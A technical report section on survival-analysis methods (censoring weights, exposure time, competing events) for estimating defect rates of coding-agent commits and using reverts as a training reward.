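Suppose a team merges 1,000 commits at a steady pace over 180 days, with the running example's defect share and discovery times, so the true 90-day revert rate is 12.6%. On day 180, 500 commits are less than 90 days old, and the team has reverted 100 of the 1,000 within 90 days of their merge. Counting the 463 newer commits that have not been reverted as correct gives a rate of 100 in 1,000, or 10.0%. Dropping them gives 100 in 537, or 18.6%, because the newer commits that were reverted stay in the data. *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* gives the general reason, which is that excluding censored cases leaves a sample with too many early events.

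Inverse-probability-of-censoring weights correct this by letting the commits with known labels stand in for the ones without. Let G(t) be the probability that a commit's follow-up is longer than t. For a horizon τ, the weights are:

- 1/G(t) for a commit reverted at time t, up to the horizon
- 1/G(τ) for a commit still standing at the horizon
- 0 for a commit that is standing but has not reached the horizon

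In the steady team, half of all commits are at least 90 days old, so a commit that has gone 90 days without a revert gets a weight of 2. A commit reverted on day 14 gets a weight of about 1.08, since nearly all commits are old enough for the developer to have seen a revert by then. The weighted revert rate averages 12.6%.

The same transfer of weight occurs with the five commits. For a horizon of 50 days, the commit whose observation ended on day 20 gets a weight of zero. The commit reverted on day 10 keeps a weight of 1, and the three observed beyond day 20 get 4/3 each. Two of those three were still unreverted at day 50, so the weighted surviving share is (4/3 + 4/3)/5, or 0.533, which matches the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

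The weights work with almost any learning algorithm, because most training code accepts a weight for each example. *Adapting machine learning techniques to censored time-to-event health record data* (Vock, Wolfson and colleagues, 2016) added them to decision trees, Bayesian networks and other standard methods to predict the five-year risk of a cardiovascular event. The predictions were better calibrated than those from three ad hoc treatments of censored patients. Developers of coding agents would have an advantage over medical researchers because follow-up usually depends only on the merge date, so they can calculate G(t) from merge dates instead of estimating it.

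The method fails when G(τ) is zero. If a checkpoint went into use 14 days ago, none of its commits can be 90 days old, and weighting cannot replace the missing ones. A small G(τ) is also a problem because a few old commits then get most of the weight. *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (2026) uses a floor of 0.02 for the estimated probability, which caps any weight at 50. The floor keeps the calculation stable but does not make the old commits more representative.

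*Balanced Policy Evaluation and Learning for Right Censored Data* (2019) uses censored outcomes to learn a policy, meaning a rule that assigns treatments to patients. The method replaces each censored survival time with the patient's expected survival time, given survival so far. This would not work for commits, because a correct commit has an infinite discovery time, which makes the expected time infinite too. The probability that a commit will still be standing at a fixed horizon is still usable. In the running example, a commit that has stood for 14 days has a 90% chance of still standing on day 90, which is S(90)/S(14), or 0.874 divided by 0.971.

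### When the worse policy looks better

Censoring causes the most error when a developer compares policies of different ages. Suppose 20% of policy A's commits are defective and 30% of policy B's are. Policy A's commits have 90 days of follow-up, and policy B's have 14. Defects in both follow the discovery times in the running example.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| True defect share, π | 20% | 30% |
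| Follow-up | 90 days | 14 days |
| Discovery probability, F(t) | 63.2% | 14.4% |
| Observed revert rate, πF(t) | 12.6% | 4.3% |
| Average reward under the simple label | 0.874 | 0.957 |
| Observed rate divided by F(t) | 20% | 30% |

Policy B is worse, but its observed revert rate is about a third of policy A's because its defects have had less time to surface. This error consistently favors the latest policy, which always has the youngest commits. A developer who used all reverts to date to compare each policy with the previous one would therefore tend to see progress whether or not there was any.

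Dividing each observed rate by F(t) recovers the true defect shares but also magnifies the noise, nearly sevenfold for policy B. With 1,000 commits from each policy, the corrected estimates have standard errors of 1.7 and 4.5 percentage points, so the ten-point difference is only about twice its standard error.

A wrong discovery curve can distort the estimate more than the noise does. Policy B's 43 reverts imply a defect share of 30% if its defects take 90 days on average to discover. If they take 60 days, the share is 21%, about the same as policy A's, and if they take 180 days, it is 58%. These cases are hard to tell apart with only two weeks of reverts.

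The developer can avoid some of this by comparing the policies at the same age. Because policy A's reverts are dated, the developer can calculate its revert rate for the first 14 days, which was 2.9%, against 4.3% for policy B. This ranks the policies correctly without a value for F(t), as long as their defects come to light equally fast. Kraishan compared commercial agents the same way, counting reverts over a 90-day window for every pull request. Cursor's A/B test of Composer also avoids the problem if edits from both versions had the same time to persist.

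Policy A's revert dates can also help estimate policy B's revert rate over longer horizons. About 23% of policy A's reverts in the first 90 days came in the first 14. If policy B follows the same pattern, its revert rate will grow from 4.3% at day 14 to about 19% by day 90, against 12.6% for policy A. This estimate needs only the shape of the discovery curve, which we can learn from old commits even though we can't learn its absolute level from them.

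### Independent censoring

Kaplan–Meier, the censored likelihood and the weights all assume independent censoring. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* explains that patients who leave observation must have the same future risk as comparable patients who stay. Similarly, a standing commit whose follow-up ends on day 20 must be as likely to need a later revert as one that has the same known features and that the developer is still watching then.

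A fixed closing date usually satisfies this requirement. Rahman and colleagues stopped observing all lines on December 31, 2025, regardless of what had happened to any particular line. A fixed date still causes bias if newer commits differ from older ones and the analysis ignores the difference. *Trial emulation and survival analysis for disease incidence registers* describes this problem among kidney transplant patients. Patients who entered the register more recently may have survived better because treatment had improved, and they also had the shortest follow-up.

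Policies A and B have the same problem in reverse. Suppose a developer pools 1,000 commits from each and fits one Kaplan–Meier curve. After day 14, only policy A's commits remain under observation, so the method applies their lower risk to policy B's commits too. The estimated 90-day revert rate is 13.3%, but the true rate for the mixture is 15.8%. Fitting a separate curve for each policy removes this error, although policy B's curve stops at day 14.

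Other departures are harder to correct because the developer may not know why the follow-up ended. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* gives the example of patients who respond badly to a drug and move to another hospital, so the study loses track of the patients who were most likely to stop taking it. A company that sells a coding agent could lose track of its failures in the same way if customers who got bad code cancelled and cut off access to their repositories. The company would still have their commits recorded as unreverted, and its estimates would be too favourable. Kraishan found that 991 of 30,721 pull requests (3.2%) had since been deleted or legally blocked, or belonged to repositories that had been, and nobody knows whether their code was worse than average. Deleting a file raises a related problem because its code can no longer be reverted.

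The records alone cannot show whether censoring is independent. Tsiatis proved in 1975 that censored data do not determine the distribution of event times without assumptions about how event times and censoring times are related. *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (2025) starts from this result. Analysts can still assume a particular relationship, as *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) does with a copula, a function that specifies how strongly the two times are related. A developer could repeat the analysis with several strengths of dependence to see whether the ranking of the policies changes.

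Without any such assumption, the data give only upper and lower bounds on the share of commits that survive. In the five-commit example, the share surviving past day 40 is between 40% and 60%, depending on whether the 20-day commit lasts that long. For policy B, whose commits all have only 14 days of follow-up, the share surviving to day 90 could be anywhere from zero to 95.7%.

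## What counts as time at risk

The survival models above measure a commit's age in calendar days from its merge, so a day of heavy use counts as the same evidence as a day of no use. Suppose two commits each contain a defect that makes the program fail once per 100,000 runs on average, and both have gone 60 days without being reverted. Customers run one commit 10,000 times a day, while the other is part of an internal report that runs 10 times a day. If each run fails independently with probability r, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn).

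| | Busy commit | Quiet commit |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 60 days | 60 days |
| Runs | 600,000 | 600 |
| Expected failures | 6 | 0.006 |
| Chance that the defect is still hidden | 0.2% | 99.4% |
| Chance that such a commit is defective, if still standing | 0.06% | 19.9% |

The last row uses the running example's defect share of 20% and assumes that any defect in these commits would fail at this rate. After sixty days without a revert, we can be nearly certain that the busy commit has no defect, but we have learned almost nothing about the quiet one, for which the same evidence would take 164 years.

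Time at risk is the part of follow-up, or the amount of use, during which a defect could have appeared and someone could have recorded it. If a is this exposure, F(a) replaces F(t) in the formula for the defective share among standing commits, and the rest of the formula stays the same. Measuring a is hard. Studies of merged agent code have followed it for periods ranging from three days to five months or more, according to a comparison by Rahman and colleagues, and all of them measured those periods in calendar time.

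### Failures per hour of execution

Early models of software reliability used calendar time. *A theory of software reliability and its application* (Musa, 1975) instead proposed execution time, the time a processor spends running the program, and converted the result to calendar time for planning. *Validity of Execution-Time Theory of Software Reliability* (Musa, 1979) then checked most of the theory's assumptions against data from development projects and a working computer centre.

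Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, put the reason in one line: "A piece of software that is never executed never fails." They treat failures as a Poisson process, the standard model for events such as calls arriving at a switchboard, and give three formulas for the number of failures to expect by execution time τ:

- If nobody changes the software, μ(τ) = λτ.
- If programmers fix faults as they appear, and all faults are equally likely to cause a failure, μ(τ) = ν₀(1 − e^(−λ₀τ/ν₀)).
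- If programmers fix faults as they appear, but some faults cause failures much more often than others, μ(τ) = (1/θ) ln(λ₀θτ + 1).

λ is a constant failure rate, λ₀ is the initial failure rate, ν₀ is the total number of failures that would ever occur, and θ sets how fast the rate falls with each fix. The formula for equally likely faults has the same shape as the running example, where 200 defective commits produce 200(1 − e^(−t/90)) discoveries by day t. The logarithmic formula starts faster and has a longer tail, which is closer to the early burst of fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues saw in agent pull requests.

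In Musa and Ackerman's worked example, testers logged 98 failures over 73 days, but the program ran for only 11 hours of processor time. Fitting the formula for equally likely faults to those hours gave an estimated total of 105 failures, leaving about seven still to come.

These models describe whole systems. For code with about five faults per thousand lines, Musa and Ackerman advise using them on components of at least 5,000 lines, or about 25 faults. A single commit rarely has more than one or two faults, so an agent developer would have to pool many commits. It is an open question whether agent commits follow any of the three curves.

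### Runs or users

The example of the two commits assumes that every run is a new chance to fail, but a script that reads the same file 10,000 times a day mostly repeats the same test.

*Deriving a Usage-Independent Software Quality Metric* (Dey and Mockus, 2020) separates the amount of use from the number of users. It uses daily Google Analytics counts, totaled for each release, from two mobile apps made by Avaya, a telephone systems company. The number of new users was the main predictor of crashes, while how long and how often each person used the app had no direct link to them. Dey and Mockus suggest that a crash depends on a particular combination of phone, operating system and habits, so a person either has it early or never has it. They propose crashes per user as a fairer measure of a release's quality.

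That would change the conclusion about the busy commit. Suppose its 600,000 runs came from 60 people, and its defect affects one user in 100,000, however many times each person runs the code. The chance that the defect is still hidden is then 99.94%, so the busy commit has been tested even less than the quiet one seemed to have been.

The evidence from the apps is limited in places because half the releases had seven users or fewer and the iOS app had only 11 releases. Dey and Mockus therefore also looked at 520 packages from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. A model using code complexity and downloads explained 64% of the variation in the number of reported issues, compared with 49% without downloads.

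Other researchers have found the same dependence on the number of users in very different software. *Customer Quality Improvement of Software Systems* (Hackbarth, Mockus and colleagues, 2014) used 272,000 installations and upgrades of an Avaya product and found that defects reported by customers rose linearly with the number of installed systems. *Impact of Installation Counts on Perceived Quality* (Herraiz, Shihab and colleagues, 2011) compared defect reports with installation counts for the packages in Debian, a free operating system. The rank correlation was only 0.45, because popular packages had either many or few reported defects, whereas unpopular ones always had few. Low use seems to limit how many defects are reported.

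Dey and Mockus warn that a company that ignores usage will reward developers of products few people use. A reward based on the absence of reverts would likewise favour an agent whose code rarely ran.

The unit of time can also change the result of a comparison. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* compares versions of the Firefox browser from short and long release cycles. Adjusted for the time between releases, the number of bugs found after release barely differed. But the typical time from starting the browser to a failure was significantly shorter for short-cycle versions.

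Runs may still be the better unit for a server that handles different data with every request. For an app that people install on their own devices, I expect users to be the better unit, but nobody has compared the two for agent commits, so it makes sense to log both where possible.

### Starting and stopping the clock

Users may not get merged code until the next release, and they may not install that release for months. Hackbarth and colleagues count time from installation and measure the share of systems with a confirmed customer-reported defect within a set period, such as three months. Avaya's standard for new releases was 2%. They include only systems installed in roughly the first seven months after a release, because later installations benefit from early fixes.

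*Interval Quality* (Mockus and Weiss, 2008) applied an earlier version of this idea to six releases of a telecommunications product. It compared the chance that a customer sees a failure soon after release with defect density, the usual count of defects relative to the amount of code. The two measures moved in opposite directions, probably because a widely installed release gets more reports even when each customer has less trouble with it.

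A feature flag separates merge from use even more sharply, because it lets a team merge code and keep it from running until someone turns the feature on.

| Case | When the clock should start | Unit | What the first 60 days after merge are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code behind a disabled feature flag | When the team turns the flag on | Runs with the flag on | Nothing while the flag is off |
| Yearly billing job | At the first billing run that includes the commit | Accounts billed | Nothing unless a billing run falls in that time |
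| Repository nobody uses | Never | – | Nothing |
| Library with millions of users | When users install a version that includes the commit | Separate installations | A great deal, if users upgrade and report failures |

Measuring time at risk from the merge always overstates exposure and makes unreverted commits look safer than they are. The first execution is the best starting point if the developer has logs, and the release date is the next best.

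Even a perfect log of runs may not be enough to measure time at risk. The yearly billing job might bill 100,000 accounts in one run, but in most years that run would give the leap-year defect no chance to appear. Time at risk depends on which defect the commit has, and a developer who already knew the defect would not need to wait for evidence.

The library case is easier because many installations can expose a rare defect quickly. Nagappan (2006) cites a study by Adams in which only 2% of the defects in eight large systems had a mean time to failure below 50 years. If machines fail independently, a defect with a mean time to failure of 50 years on one machine would take an average of about 18 days to appear across 1,000 machines, and about 26 minutes across a million.

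Time at risk should end when someone records a defect or when the code stops running, for instance because the team turns off its feature flag. A new release does not end it, since Dey and Mockus saw people keep using old releases long after newer ones came out. A commit's time at risk therefore adds up over every version that includes it.

### From a failure to a record

A failure counts as evidence only if it reaches the commit's record. Hackbarth and colleagues describe several rounds of screening at Avaya, after which less than 1% of customers' service requests became recorded defects. Many of those requests must have been about something other than failures, so we can't use the figure to estimate what share of real failures went unrecorded.

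Tracing a defect to its commit adds further errors. Researchers often use an algorithm called SZZ, which traces a bug fix back to the commit that introduced the bug. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that changing the method for comparing two versions of a file changes SZZ's result for 6% to 13% of fixes. They also cite a finding that a third of bug reports are misclassified, for example because a feature request is labeled "bug".

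Let q be the chance that a single failure leads to a recorded defect, and let s be the chance that the project's history allows anyone to trace the defect to its commit at all. With r as the failure rate per run and a as the number of runs,

F(a) = s(1 − e^(−rqa))

The busy commit had six expected failures. If only one failure in 100 leads to a record, and tracing always works, the commit still has a 94% chance of a clean record after 60 days. More use would eventually make up for a low q, because each failure is another chance to report the defect, but it can't make up for a low s. If s is 0.8, a fifth of defective commits will never have a defect recorded against them. In the running example, 4.8% of standing commits would then be defective however long the developer waited.

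The value of q also depends on the kind of defect. Monitoring software can log a crash automatically, but a wrong total on an invoice goes unnoticed unless a customer checks the arithmetic. A developer who counts runs without asking who would notice a failure will be overconfident in code whose failures are hard to notice.

### Informative censoring

Statisticians call censoring informative when it breaks the independence assumption, as it does when customers cancel after receiving bad code. Abandoned repositories can have the same effect. When a project's maintainers leave, nobody is there to revert a commit, but the developer's database may go on adding days to the commit's age.

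Suppose half of the 1,000 commits in the running example are in repositories that their owners abandon on day 30. The other half are in repositories that stay active, and the developer checks all the commits on day 90.

| Situation | Defect share in abandoned and active repositories | What the developer does | Estimated 90-day revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody abandons anything | – | Counts reverts | 12.6% |
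| Abandonment unrelated to quality | 20% and 20% | Keeps the clock running | 9.2% |
| Abandonment unrelated to quality | 20% and 20% | Censors at day 30 | 12.6% |
| Bad code leads to abandonment | 30% and 10% | Censors at day 30 | 9.1% |

Ending a commit's time at risk when the code is abandoned fixes the estimate only if the abandoned code was no worse than the rest. If it was worse, the Kaplan–Meier method estimates the missing months from the history of better code. Splitting the commits by features that predict abandonment, such as team size, can reduce this error but may not remove it.

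Abandonment is also hard to date, because commit activity doesn't reliably show whether people use the code. A finished library may go a year without a commit while millions of people use it, and a busy repository may contain a program that nobody runs. A commit is at risk only while people use the code and someone is still around to record its defects.

Lost telemetry causes a similar problem. Telemetry is the usage data a program sends back to its maker, and a severe defect can crash the program before it sends anything. The record then ends at the moment of failure, and a simple analysis counts the commit as censored when it should count as defective. A developer should treat a sudden loss of data after an update as a possible failure, and check whether such losses are more common for one policy than another.

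### Changes that never merge

A change that reviewers reject never enters the main branch, so its time at risk is zero. All the figures for π in this report describe merged commits, so they exclude some of the agent's worst work, which reviewers rejected.

This selection can make an improving policy look worse. Suppose an old checkpoint writes 1,000 changes, of which 200 have obvious defects and 100 have subtle ones. Reviewers reject the obviously defective changes and merge the other 800, so 12.5% of the merged commits are defective. A new checkpoint makes no obvious mistakes but 150 subtle ones, and reviewers merge all 1,000 changes. The overall defect rate has halved from 30% to 15%, but the rate among merged commits has risen from 12.5% to 15%. The new checkpoint saves reviewers a lot of work but also puts more hidden defects into the project, and data on merged commits alone would show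 only the increase in hidden defects.

Counting every rejected change as defective would be a different error. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected clear failures by the agent. Teams also reject changes because priorities shift or someone else has already solved the problem. A developer should report the merge rate next to the revert rate and keep rejected changes out of the survival model.

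### Exposure data an agent developer could collect

Usage data are scarce. *Call graph neighbourhood and fault prediction* (The Shape of Code, 2026) argues that reliable fault prediction is almost impossible because it is difficult to find out how many people use a program, and how. Companies that run or monitor their own products have more of this data. Rotella, Chulani and Goyal, at the network equipment maker Cisco, describe a measure of defects per million hours of use.

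A company that sells a coding agent usually doesn't operate the software its agent helps write. With access to the repository, the company can see merge dates, release dates, automated test runs and sometimes the settings of feature flags. For public packages it can also use download counts, although these include automated traffic. Dey and Mockus use an estimate of about 50 automated downloads a day per package, so a package with 1,500 downloads a month may have no human users.

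Getting better data requires the customer's help. Musa and Ackerman proposed building usage meters into products to count transactions or commands, and having customers report the readings periodically and whenever something failed. A modern equivalent would be for customers to agree to share request counts and error logs for each release. Even a yes-or-no record of whether a commit's changed lines had ever run in production would identify the commits whose age should not count as time at risk.

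Substituting an average for missing exposure data makes standing commits look much too safe. Suppose half of a group of commits run 10,000 times a day and half run 10 times a day, and the developer can't tell which are which. Using the average of 5,005 runs a day gives a standing commit a 1.2% chance of being defective after 60 days. Averaging the chance that a defect stays hidden over the two groups gives the correct figure of 11.1%. Nearly all the remaining risk is in the code that hardly runs.

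A developer should therefore calculate the result for a low, a middle and a high level of use, and leave a commit's probability at π when there is no sign that its code has run. Random assignment is more useful than any estimate of exposure for comparing two checkpoints. If the developer randomly assigns each task in the same set of repositories to one checkpoint or the other, both sets of commits should get similar use. Use will still differ if one checkpoint tends to put more of its code behind disabled flags or in files that nobody runs, so the developer needs to check for this.

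## Reverts, fixes, rewrites and deletions as different endings

Even with a perfect record of use, a developer has to decide which endings count against the agent. If the team discovers the leap-year defect in the billing function, it might revert the commit, or a programmer might correct the one line that counts the days. If nobody notices the defect, the team might still delete the function a month later because the company has changed its prices. All three endings stop the faulty code from running, but a count of reverts would include only the first.

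| Ending | Example in the billing function | Evidence of a defect? |
|---|---|---|
| Revert | The team undoes the whole commit | Often, but teams also revert sound code |
| Corrective fix | A programmer corrects the day count | Yes, if the commit introduced the error |
| Feature edit | A programmer adds a second currency | No |
| Rewrite | A programmer restructures the function | No, though it may remove a defect that nobody noticed |
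| Move | A programmer puts the function in another file | No, and the code is still in use |
| Deletion | The team removes the function | Usually not, but nobody will find a defect in it afterwards |

Reverts are only a small part of what happens to code. In the independent preprint *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) traced 32.5 million lines through the histories of 120 TypeScript projects. In a sample of about two million lines, 15.3% disappeared along with their whole file, and another 10.3% disappeared in edits that deleted more than 20 lines of a file. Programmers deleted or rewrote 20.5% in smaller edits, and 46.3% were unchanged when the data ended. Gurov did not sort the edits by purpose, so we can't tell how many repaired a defect.

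Moves and rewrites are easy to mistake for deletions, because Git's diff lists the old line as removed and the new one as added. Gurov matched old lines to new ones and found that 8.3 million lines listed as removed had instead been moved to another file (1.8 million) or rewritten (6.5 million). Counting these as deletions would reduce the median life of a line from 3.0 years to 1.3.

### Repairs without reverts, and reverts without defects

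Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for fixes, not reverts, to measure how often merged agent pull requests needed repair within 30 days. They looked for later pull requests that carried a "fix" tag and edited at least one of the same files, and found a candidate for 22.9% of the agent merges. Human annotators and a language model then checked whether each candidate repaired the earlier change, which reduced the share to 4.5%. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

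In the running example, every discovery led to a revert. Suppose instead that the team reverts a quarter of the defective commits it discovers and repairs the rest in place. By day 90, it has discovered 126 of the 200 defective commits but reverted only 32. Of the 968 commits without a revert, 17.4% were defective when the team merged them, only slightly less than the 20% for all commits. Rewarding every unreverted commit would also reward 94 commits whose defects the team has already found and repaired.

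Correct commits can also be reverted. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* leaves reverts out of its main outcomes because they can result from refactoring, redesign or other maintenance, but it does not measure how often this happens. Even a low rate would matter, since most commits are correct. If the team also reverts 3% of its 800 correct commits for such reasons, the total rises from 32 reverts to 56, and 43% of the reverted commits are correct.

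### Competing events

A competing event is an ending after which nobody can observe the event of interest. If the event of interest is a corrective fix, deleting the function is a competing event, because nobody will repair a function that no longer exists. Moving the function to another file is not, because programmers can still find and repair the defect there.

For each kind of ending k, the cause-specific hazard h_k is the rate at which that ending occurs among commits that have had no ending so far. To estimate it, an analyst censors each commit that ends in some other way, on the day it ends. The cumulative incidence I_k is the share of all merged commits that have had ending k by a given follow-up. With follow-up divided into periods,

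I_k = the sum over periods of (share of commits with no ending so far × h_k in that period)

Every kind of ending reduces the share of changes with no ending so far, so frequent deletion lowers the cumulative incidence of fixes even when the hazard of a fix stays the same.

The Fine–Gray model relates a commit's features directly to the cumulative incidence. To do this, it keeps commits in the denominator after a competing event:

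Fine–Gray hazard = new endings of kind k in the period / all commits that have not yet had ending k

Suppose two agents each have 1,000 merged commits. Every month, the team fixes 2% of each agent's remaining commits. It also deletes 10% of agent A's remaining commits, because A mostly writes prototypes, but only 1% of agent B's.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed each month, among commits that remain | 2% | 2% |
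| Deleted each month, among commits that remain | 10% | 1% |
| Deleted within a year | 654 | 102 |
| Fixed within a year | 131 | 204 |
| Fixed within a year if the team never deleted anything | 215 | 215 |

The two agents' code needs fixing at the same rate, so the cause-specific hazard is 2% a month for both. Agent A has fewer fixes by the end of the year only because the team has deleted most of its code. In month 12, the team fixes about 5 of the 245 commits that remain from agent A, which is 2%. The Fine–Gray calculation also includes the 629 deleted commits, so it divides the same 5 fixes by 874 and gives 0.6%.

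A manager who wants to know how many fixes to budget for needs the cumulative incidence and should use the Fine–Gray model to estimate it. A developer who wants to know whether an agent writes faulty code should use the cause-specific hazard. A reward based on cumulative incidence would favour agent A for writing code that people throw away.

The last row of the table shows the Kaplan–Meier estimate with commits censored when the team deletes them. This estimate assumes that the deleted commits would have needed fixing as often as the rest. If the team scrapped agent A's prototypes because they kept breaking, the worst code has left the sample, and both this estimate and the cause-specific hazard make agent A look better than it is.

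### Time counted after the code is gone

An analyst can end up with the Fine–Gray calculation by accident. Gurov wanted the cause-specific hazard of removal, so the analysis should have censored each line when someone rewrote it. But the program that loaded the data left out the table of rewrites, so 19.8% of the lines in the sample stayed at risk for an average of 1,081 days after they had been rewritten.

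Epidemiologists call such a period immortal time, because the event cannot happen during it. It makes a feature look protective even if the feature only makes a competing event more likely. In Gurov's faulty analysis, lines with more tokens had a hazard ratio of 0.755 in their first 90 days and 0.691 after a year, so the protection seemed to grow as lines aged. The corrected ratios were 0.789 in the first 90 days and 0.896 after a year, and the latter was no longer statistically significant. Deliberately fitting a Fine–Gray model reproduced the faulty estimates. Gurov found the mistake only by comparing the database query with the definition in the paper.

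A company training a coding agent could make the same mistake by continuing to count a commit's age after programmers have replaced all its code. The agent would then build up a long record without reverts for code that nobody runs.

### Agent code in 182 repositories

Xia and Miller used both kinds of model in their study of 182 repositories. They followed lines merged between May 2025 and May 2026 and classified the purpose of each later commit by the files it changed and its message wording, using a language model for unclear cases. They then labeled each line's ending with the purpose of the commit that changed it. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the ending was more common for agent lines than for human lines, and 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

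| Ending | Cox hazard ratio | Fine–Gray ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | 1.11 (0.85–1.45) | – |
| Any corrective change | 1.49 (1.05–2.12) | 1.46 (1.02–2.08) |
| Bug fix | 1.51 (1.06–2.16) | 1.45 (1.02–2.07) |
| Revert | 1.42 (0.57–3.54) | 1.39 (0.55–3.49) |
| Feature edit | – | 0.71 (0.49–1.02) |
| Style or formatting | – | 0.48 (0.33–0.68) |

Agent and human code show no clear difference when every change is counted. Reverts alone are also inconclusive, because the interval runs from a 43% lower rate to one 3.5 times as high. The difference appears in corrective changes, especially bug fixes. By 180 days after the merge, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

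Those percentages aren't defect rates, because a bug-fixing commit can change lines that were not faulty. Rahman and colleagues cite a finding that up to 15% of bug fixes also contain unrelated changes. The Cox and Fine–Gray ratios are similar, probably because most lines were still unchanged when the study ended and so had not had a competing event.

In the raw figures, 75.8% of agent lines were still unchanged when the study ended, compared with 65.6% of human lines. This gap could arise in at least two ways even if agent lines change no more slowly than human ones.

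Unequal follow-up is one possible explanation for the gap. Xia and Miller note that the agent lines tend to be younger, so people have had less time to change them. With the same constant hazard for every line, the gap would appear if agent lines had about two thirds as much follow-up as human lines.

Differences between repositories could also produce it. Here is an invented example with the same totals:

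| Repository | Agent lines | Share changed | Human lines | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 800 | 18% | 200 | 16% |
| Busy | 200 | 49% | 800 | 39% |
| Both together | 1,000 | 24.2% | 1,000 | 34.4% |

In each repository, people change a larger share of the agent-written lines than of the human-written lines. Agent-written lines still survive more often overall because most of them are in the repository where code changes less often.

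Xia and Miller's hazard ratio deals with both problems by comparing lines of the same age within the same repository. It also adjusts for file type. Their paper does not report how much of the raw gap comes from each problem. They repeated the survival comparison using only the months in which both groups were common, and the differences at 90, 180 and 270 days kept the same direction and about the same size.

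The overall ratio of 1.11 is also an average over very different projects. Agent lines changed faster relative to human lines in projects that merged more code without review, with the ratio rising by about 6% for every ten percentage points of unreviewed merges. But six project characteristics together explained only 6% of the ratio's variation between projects.

### The same lines under 88 analyses

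*Will It Survive?* reports a hazard ratio of 0.83 in favour of agent code, but it counts any modification as the event. Rahman and colleagues looked for hidden defects by comparing the reasons for changes to agent and human code. Corrective commits made up 35.6% of the commits that modified agent code and 32.5% of those that modified human code, a difference too small to suggest much either way.

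The result also depends on the period measured. Agent and human lines changed at nearly the same rate in the first 14 days (a ratio of 1.01), but the ratio was 0.65 after day 90.

Most of the advantage came from Copilot and Codex. The ratio was 0.76 for the four agents that work under closer human supervision, and 0.95 for Devin, which works more independently. But the supervised agents' pull requests were typically merged in June 2025, while the human ones were typically merged in April. Comparing pull requests only within the same repository and month raised the supervised ratio to 0.96, with an interval of 0.74 to 1.24. This estimate is imprecise because few repositories had both supervised-agent and human pull requests in the same month.

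In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman and colleagues analysed the same code in 88 ways. They varied how they followed a line, which files they included, what they counted as a unit and as a modification, and whether they compared code across all repositories or only within each one.

| | Agent code lasts longer | No significant difference | Agent code changes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
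| Supervised agents | 24 | 19 | 1 |
| Devin | 1 | 40 | 3 |

The choice of weighting alone can reverse the direction of the Devin estimate. In the comparison across repositories, Devin's hazard ratio is 0.90 if every line counts equally, 1.19 if every pull request does, and 1.56 if every block of consecutive added lines does. Most of this difference comes from one pull request with 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all Devin's lines in the study. People changed only 4.8% of those lines. Without that pull request, the line-level ratio rises from 0.90 to 1.42.

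Rewarding each merged commit is closest to counting every pull request equally. If the reward is instead based on the share of an agent's lines that survive, a single very large file could dominate it.

The Devin line-level ratio is 0.90, with an interval of 0.88 to 0.91 if every line is treated as independent. Clustering the standard errors by repository, which allows for lines that change together, leaves the ratio the same but widens the interval to 0.43 to 1.89. After this correction, Devin's code still changes sooner in three analyses, about as many as Rahman and colleagues found when they randomly shuffled the authorship labels.

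Only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and human code, so the within-repository comparison could reliably detect only a hazard ratio below 0.32 or above 3.13. The wide interval therefore doesn't show that Devin's code is as good as human code. A company that tested two checkpoints on a handful of customers' repositories would have the same problem, however many lines the agents wrote.

Classifying the purpose of a change adds another source of error. In the first study, searching for parts of words would have put 29.7% of the commits that modified agent code in the preventive category, instead of 3.9%, because the security keyword "auth" also matches the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commit messages. In another case, keyword rules labelled a commit with "fix" in its title as corrective, although it changed 128 of Devin's lines only to meet a project's style rules.

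Rahman and colleagues re-ran Xia and Miller's corrective analysis on their own data to see how much such errors matter. The hazard ratio was 0.68 with labels that relied mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models, but neither was statistically significant. The 1.37 is more credible because the language models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other, while the keyword rules did much worse. It is in line with Xia and Miller's 1.49 but too uncertain to confirm it.

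Popescu and colleagues had found that human commits kept all their lines more often than commits from any of five agents, and Kraishan had found that the amount of follow-up work differed between agents. When Rahman and colleagues repeated both analyses by comparing code within the same repository, the only difference they found was that Copilot's code lasted longer than human code.

### Predicting the ending

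A reward model has to predict what will happen to a particular piece of code, so it matters which endings are predictable. Gurov trained models on up to 196 features known when a line entered the project, and scored the models by concordance, the share of pairs of lines that a model ranks in the right order (guessing gives 0.5).

| Event | Concordance within a project |
|---|---|
| Any change | 0.55–0.57 |
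| Removal with the file or in a bulk edit | 0.55–0.56 |
| Deletion or rewrite in a small edit | 0.71 |

Whole-file and bulk removals usually follow decisions about a feature or module, and the models could barely predict which lines in a project would be removed this way. Small revisions were moderately predictable, but combining them with the other endings hid that. Rewarding any kind of survival would therefore give the agent a lot of credit and blame for decisions that had little to do with its code.

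A small revision does not necessarily mean the code had a defect. Gurov read the top 40 lines in an early ranking, and 37 were leftover debugging output, overlong lines, import or export lists, or version numbers. People were likely to change those lines, but most of the changes would be routine tidying.

The same study shows how the choice of test set can exaggerate a model's accuracy. Gurov first split lines into training and test sets by file, using only features known when each line was added. This gave a concordance of 0.83 for predicting removal. Training on earlier lines and testing on later ones gave 0.72 for the same half-year. Within projects, concordance was 0.71 with the split by file and 0.61 with the split by time.

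The file split leaked information because a single commit often adds lines to several files, and the split put some of those lines in the training set and others in the test set. Lines from the same commit share their circumstances and often end the same way. A reward model would benefit from the same leak if a pull request were split between its training and test sets. A developer should instead train on commits merged before a certain date, test on later ones, and repeat this for several dates. The repetition matters because Gurov's results for removal ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 depending on the date.

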